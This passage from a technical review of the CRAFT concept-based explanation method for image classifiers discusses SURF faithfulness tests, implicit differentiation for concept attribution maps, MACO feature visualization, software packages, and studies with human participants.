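Bhusal and colleagues did not test their concepts on people, and they acknowledge that the penalty may affect how easy the concepts are to interpret. For a network that recognizes hair colour, CRAFT's top concept for "gray hair" showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. They take this as a sign that the network relies on the face. The deletion scores support that reading to some extent, but they have the same limits as in the original tests. The "train" result is stronger evidence because it compares the rebuilt activations directly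 with the network's output, without using importance scores.

### A test without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests because setting a concept's coefficient to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may disturb others. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on them.

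The second objection applies equally to the random masks behind the Sobol index. It is weaker at the last layer, where the logit is a plain sum and removing a concept subtracts exactly its contribution. It is serious at earlier layers because the rest of the network is non-linear.

Their alternative, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), checks whether a simple calculation from the explanation reproduces the network's output. For each category it multiplies every concept's coefficient by its importance and adds the results:

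estimated logit = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_ru_r

Here αᵢ is the importance score of concept i. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the calculation has to be simple because it stands for what a person would do in their head with the explanation. They compare the estimates with the network's output for all categories. Their probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1.

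They first tested SURF on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The exact weights of the last layer should score perfectly, and explanations with random parts should score worse. They then tested seven existing methods on a ResNet-50 they had adapted to the 101 categories of the Caltech-101 collection. Each method had five concepts per category, except the SAE, which shares its concepts among categories. It had 505 in total and used five at a time. MCD, another of the methods, represents each concept by several directions instead of one.

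| Explanation | Same top answer as the network | Probability error | Mean logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights of the last layer | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Exact directions, random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 | 2.70 |
| Random directions and importances | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

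CRAFT usually picked out the right category, but its probability error was almost as high as a completely random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They attribute part of the problem to building each concept bank from a single category's pictures. SURF uses the "chain saw" bank to estimate the chain saw logit for every picture, including pictures of rabbits, which the bank was not built to describe.

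This describes CRAFT's limits fairly, but it is a harsh standard for a method that explains one category at a time. A more basic problem is that SURF uses importance scores as weights in a sum, while CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and have no sign. So in the example with contributions of 3, 1 and −2, increasing the third concept lowers the real logit but raises SURF's estimate.

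The scale of SURF's sum is also wrong. Doubling a CAV and halving its coefficients changes neither the reconstruction nor the Sobol index, but it halves that concept's term in the sum. At the last layer, the indices also add up to 1, so the estimated logit is a weighted average of the coefficients and may be much smaller than the real logit.

Small logits produce nearly equal probabilities. If one of 101 categories has a logit 7 higher than each of the others, its probability is about 92%. If we divide every logit by ten, that category still ranks first, but its probability falls to 2%. This would explain how CRAFT could give the right category nine times out of ten and still have a probability error close to that of random explanations. The table's second row shows the same pattern for exact directions with random importances.

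Kumar and Ahuja ran CRAFT's published code with its Sobol-based importance scores, and they describe no rescaling or added signs in the appendix. For MCD, they calculated each importance score from the last layer's weights, which gives it the right sign and scale. They could have done the same for CRAFT by using vᵢ · w. The gap between CRAFT and MCD therefore reflects the choice of importance score as well as the quality of the concepts.

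The missing sign may also explain the result of another of their experiments. A network had to decide which of a list of attributes were present in photographs of faces, and CRAFT's estimates matched the correct answers only 19.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Apart from a constant offset, a sum of non-negative coefficients multiplied by non-negative indices can only count towards "present", so it will be wrong about most attributes that are absent.

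Scale alone can't explain all of CRAFT's results, though. Dividing all logits by the same number never changes the top answer, yet CRAFT's agreement with the network fell to 51.0% on VGG11 and 8.4% on InceptionV3, two older classifiers, compared with 62.4% and 72.0%, respectively, for the SAE. Missing signs, scales that differ between categories, and concept banks that fail on other categories' pictures could all contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

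SURF shows that combining CRAFT's coefficients with its importance scores doesn't give the network's output. It doesn't show that the Sobol index ranks the concepts within a category incorrectly, because it never tests that ranking directly. Comparing the concepts themselves would require giving CRAFT the signed weights that MCD received. Even that comparison would cover only the final layer, where the exact contributions are available and there is little need for a Sobol index. There is more reason to use the index at earlier layers, where concepts can interact, but neither SURF nor the optimality theorem applies there.

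## Showing concepts to people, and what tests with people found

A ranking of concepts is useful only if people can tell what each concept is. CRAFT shows a concept in three ways. The crops with the highest coefficients for the concept show what it looks like in real photographs. A concept attribution map is a heatmap of where that one concept appears in a given photograph. A synthetic image, generated to match the concept's CAV, shows the concept independently of any particular photograph.

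Choosing the crops takes no extra computation, since the factorization already provides their coefficients. But a crop shows everything inside its rectangle, so it may be unclear which part the concept stands for. The heatmap and the synthetic image may help clarify this.

### Locating a concept in a picture

A concept attribution map can work like an ordinary gradient heatmap, with a concept coefficient in place of the logit. If a = g(x) stands for the activations of picture x, the chain rule splits the derivative into two parts:

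∂u/∂x = ∂u/∂a · ∂a/∂x

Standard software computes the second part by working backwards through the network. The first part is harder because CRAFT finds the coefficients by solving an optimization problem rather than from a formula, so the gradient has to pass through the solution of that problem.

A tempting shortcut is the pseudo-inverse of the concept bank, a fixed matrix that gives the best coefficients when they may also be negative. For the small bank with the CAVs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), it gives

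u₁ = (4a₁ − a₂ + a₃) / 9

u₂ = (−2a₁ + 5a₂ + 4a₃) / 9

For the crop (4, 1, 3), the pseudo-inverse gives 2 and 1, as before. But for a crop with activations (7, 1, 0), it gives 3 and −1, and CRAFT doesn't allow negative amounts. The correct coefficients are 2.8 and 0, so replacing the −1 with zero would not be enough, because the first coefficient has to change too. The derivatives are also wrong. With the pseudo-inverse, a small increase in a₂ raises u₂, but the true u₂ stays at zero. Such cases are normal, since roughly half of the coefficients were zero in the group's own measurements of NMF.

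Fel and colleagues instead start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any correct solution must satisfy. For one crop and a fixed bank, they are

Wᵀ(Wu − a) = ū, with u ≥ 0, ū ≥ 0 and uᵢūᵢ = 0 for every concept i

Here ūᵢ is the rate at which half the squared reconstruction error grows when uᵢ increases. The last condition means that at least one of uᵢ and ūᵢ is zero. If a concept is active (uᵢ > 0), its rate is zero, so no small change in its amount would improve the reconstruction. If it is inactive, its rate can't be negative, so adding a little of it wouldn't improve the reconstruction either. For the crop (7, 1, 0), the rates are 0 for the first concept and 1.8 for the second.

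The implicit function theorem turns these conditions into a derivative. If we write the equations as F((u, ū), a) = 0, then a small change in a must change u and ū in such a way that the equations still hold. Therefore

∂(u, ū)/∂a = −(∂₁F)⁻¹ ∂₂F

where ∂₁F contains the derivatives of the equations with respect to u and ū, and ∂₂F those with respect to a. With a fixed bank, the result is simple. Let Wₛ contain only the CAVs of the active concepts. Their coefficients and derivatives are

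uₛ = (WₛᵀWₛ)⁻¹Wₛᵀa

∂uₛ/∂a = (WₛᵀWₛ)⁻¹Wₛᵀ

and the derivatives of the inactive concepts are zero. This is the pseudo-inverse again, but only of the active part of the bank. For the crop (7, 1, 0), the derivative of u₁ is (2, 0, 1)/5, or (0.4, 0, 0.2). The full pseudo-inverse would give (0.44, −0.11, 0.11). The formula fails only where a concept is on the point of becoming active, or where one active CAV is a combination of the others.

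This approach also saves computation because the software doesn't have to retrace every step of the solver. But Fel and colleagues had to write their own solver, since the one in the scikit-learn library doesn't return ū.

Implicit differentiation lets any gradient-based attribution method produce a map for a concept. The maps for "chain saw" use Grad-CAM. Methods that cover parts of the picture don't need the derivative, since they can solve for the coefficients again after each change.

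A concept attribution map shows which pixels make a concept present, but not whether the concept affects the classifier's answer. A gradient map is blank for an inactive concept, so it can't show that a picture nearly contains that concept. By default, the software that Fel and colleagues document shows a concept only where its map exceeds the 90th percentile for that picture. This cutoff is relative to each picture, so the display can mislead by showing a faint concept over as large an area as a strong one.

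### Generating an image of a concept

The synthetic images come from feature visualization, a technique that repeatedly adjusts a picture to increase a chosen number inside the network. For the concept with CAV wᵢ, the CRAFT paper maximizes

(g(x) · wᵢ) × cos(g(x), wᵢ)

minus a penalty for unnatural pictures. The first factor grows with the amount of the concept. The second is the cosine of the angle between the activations and the CAV, and it favours pictures that contain little else. Fel and colleagues generated images for three categories and judged by eye that they matched the crops.

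Without a penalty or some other restriction, feature visualization tends to produce noisy patterns that strongly activate the network but mean nothing to people. The usual remedy relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low frequencies carry the broad shapes, and high frequencies carry the fine detail. The standard method, from 2017, amplifies the low frequencies and looks for a picture that still strongly activates the network after random shifts, rotations and other changes.

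Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this method fails on large modern networks. They used a vision transformer to generate pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the pictures had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. Pictures from older networks such as VGG did not. Fel and colleagues suspect that amplifying the low frequencies no longer limits the high ones when a network is very deep. Some researchers search only among pictures that a generative model can produce. These pictures look realistic, but it is hard to tell how much of each reflects the classifier and how much the generative model.

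Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[L(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))], with r = E[|F(x)|]

Here F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns the waves back into a picture. The magnitudes r are averages over natural images such as those in ImageNet, and φ contains the phases. L is the number to maximize, such as the match with a CAV, and τ is a random change to the picture. The only two changes MACO uses are adding noise and taking a crop that covers about a quarter of the picture on average. The final image is F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ*)).

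Because the magnitude r is fixed, the optimization can move fine detail around but can't add any. Fel and colleagues fixed it because people recognize objects mainly by phase. The drawback is that MACO has to give every image as much fine detail as the average photograph, even though a clear sky contains less and a wire fence contains more. Fel and colleagues concede that some features, including misleading ones the network has learned, may only be visible in images that depart from the natural spectrum.

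MACO uses a transparency map to hide the less relevant parts of the image. It averages the gradient at each pixel over all optimization steps and fades out the pixels with low averages. This adds almost no computation because the optimization needs these gradients anyway.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the standard Fourier method on 500 images per network, each generated to maximize one category's logit. The plausibility score measures how far an image's activations are from those of real photographs of its category. FID measures the distance between the whole set of generated images and a set of real ones. Lower scores are better on both measures. The last column shows how often, on average, six other classifiers assigned the image to the intended category.

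| Network | Plausibility: MACO / Fourier | FID: MACO / Fourier | Recognized by other classifiers: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

The first two measures give higher scores to images that resemble photographs, and MACO is partly designed to produce that resemblance. The third is stronger evidence that the images contain real features of the category, but it favours features that many networks share. An analyst looking for one network's peculiar shortcut may need an image that other networks would not recognize. Another experiment in the paper suggests a related trade-off between how natural an image looks and how strongly the network responds to it. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency map and both random changes, the logit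 rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs.

Fel and colleagues also tested MACO images on 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would excite a given output of the network more. People who had seen MACO images chose correctly significantly more often than people who had seen images from the standard method. Results with the standard method did not differ significantly from results with no images, and the transparency map made no significant difference to MACO's results. The study used whole categories, not CRAFT's concepts, so it doesn't show that MACO images make a concept easier to recognize. Fel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which real example pictures helped people more than synthetic ones, and they recommend using MACO images alongside the crops.

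### Lens, Xplique and the Craft package

Serre Lab's *LENS Project* is a website that shows the ten most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in a ResNet-50, with a synthetic image for each concept. Clicking on an image brings up the matching crops. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle, and the site calls the handle a bias. The site defines a concept's importance as its share of the summed logits of all the pictures that the network assigns to the category, so these scores are not Sobol indices.

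People can analyse their own networks with the small Craft package, which works with the two main programming frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Fel and colleagues recommend using at least 500 pictures of the category being analysed. The package was still at version 0.0.3 in August 2026, but researchers continue to use the code. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, applied it to a ResNet-18 after deleting up to 70% of its weights. For the category "parachute", the concepts stayed clear with 10 to 20% of the weights deleted and became increasingly mixed from 30% onwards, although accuracy barely changed. This result is suggestive, but Suwal and colleagues judged the concepts by eye and for only one category.

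Xplique, a larger toolbox from the same research project, includes CRAFT and many attribution methods. PyPI's *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, the download page for version 1.4.0, lists CRAFT for both TensorFlow and PyTorch, but MACO only for TensorFlow. Some methods may not work with TensorFlow 2.16 or later, according to the same page. Development slowed after Xplique 1.4.0 came out in October 2024, but piwheels' *Xplique* lists three releases in February 2026.

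Xplique's documentation presents recursion as one of CRAFT's three main ingredients but describes no function that performs it, so users have to do the recursion themselves.

### Whether people find the sub-concepts clearer

Fel and colleagues tested recursion with 73 unpaid volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In the first test, participants saw five crops from one category. Four showed the same concept and one, the intruder, showed another. If a concept is coherent, the intruder should be easy to find. Each person did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts.

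| Participants | Found the intruder, concepts | Found the intruder, sub-concepts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| 37 laypeople | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Guessing would give 20%, so both kinds of group meant something to people. The benefit of recursion is less certain. Recursion raised scores by about five percentage points for experts and six for laypeople, and only the gain for laypeople was statistically significant, by a small margin.

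In the other test, participants saw a crop and chose which of two groups containing it suited it better, the original concept or the sub-concept. Experts chose the sub-concept 76% of the time and laypeople 75%, far above chance. But a narrower group will usually resemble any of its members more closely. If recursion had only sorted parachutes by colour, people would probably still have matched a red parachute to the red group. The preference shows that sub-concepts are more uniform, but not that they are easier to understand.

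### Whether concepts help people predict the classifier

The most demanding test repeated the experiment that had shown the limits of heatmaps, using the same three tasks: huskies and wolves, leaves, and foxes. Participants on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk completed three sessions. In each, they studied five pictures and then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. Fel and colleagues tested ACE, the full version of CRAFT, and a version of CRAFT that showed the concepts without the concept attribution maps.

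As in the earlier study, the utility score is people's average accuracy with explanations divided by their average accuracy without them. For huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT were 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% accurate in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. People without explanations averaged 61.6%. The score is therefore 94.5 / 61.6 = 1.53.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
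|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with concept attribution maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the husky task, CRAFT's users were 12 percentage points more accurate than Grad-CAM's and 24 points more accurate than ACE's. The concept attribution maps accounted for about 10 points, which suggests that showing both what the model detects and where it detects it works better on this task than showing only one. A group of similar crops can also make it easy to see that a model relies on the background.

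On the leaves, CRAFT beat the best heatmap by only about one percentage point of accuracy (86.1% against 85.0%). With 32 participants giving 21 answers each, chance would typically shift CRAFT's average by at least that much. The paper's abstract calls the improvement on these two tasks significant, but the paper gives no p-values or margins of error for the results.

Another weakness of the comparison with heatmaps is that Fel and colleagues evidently reused earlier results. The scores for heatmaps and for learning without explanations are identical to those that Colin and colleagues had published, and the CRAFT paper's appendix lists participants only for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT. Differences between the two groups of recruits could therefore have affected the scores, although they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for huskies. The comparison between CRAFT and ACE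 doesn't have this problem. The appendix also gives a total of 84 participants for the husky task, although the three groups of 32, 22 and 22 add up to 76.

The fox task matters most for the argument behind CRAFT, because CRAFT was designed to supply the "what" that Colin and colleagues said heatmaps lacked on this task. But people who used CRAFT averaged 52%, close to guessing, while people without explanations averaged 60%. ACE and the concepts-only version of CRAFT also scored well below 1. These results don't support the idea that the missing "what" was the main obstacle.

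The idea could still be right if CRAFT showed participants the wrong concepts. It factorizes each category separately, so it may find fur and ears for both kinds of fox without showing how the network tells one kind's ears from the other's. Participants would then have more pictures to study but no rule for telling the categories apart. Fel and colleagues did not test this explanation, and say only that the third task needs more work.
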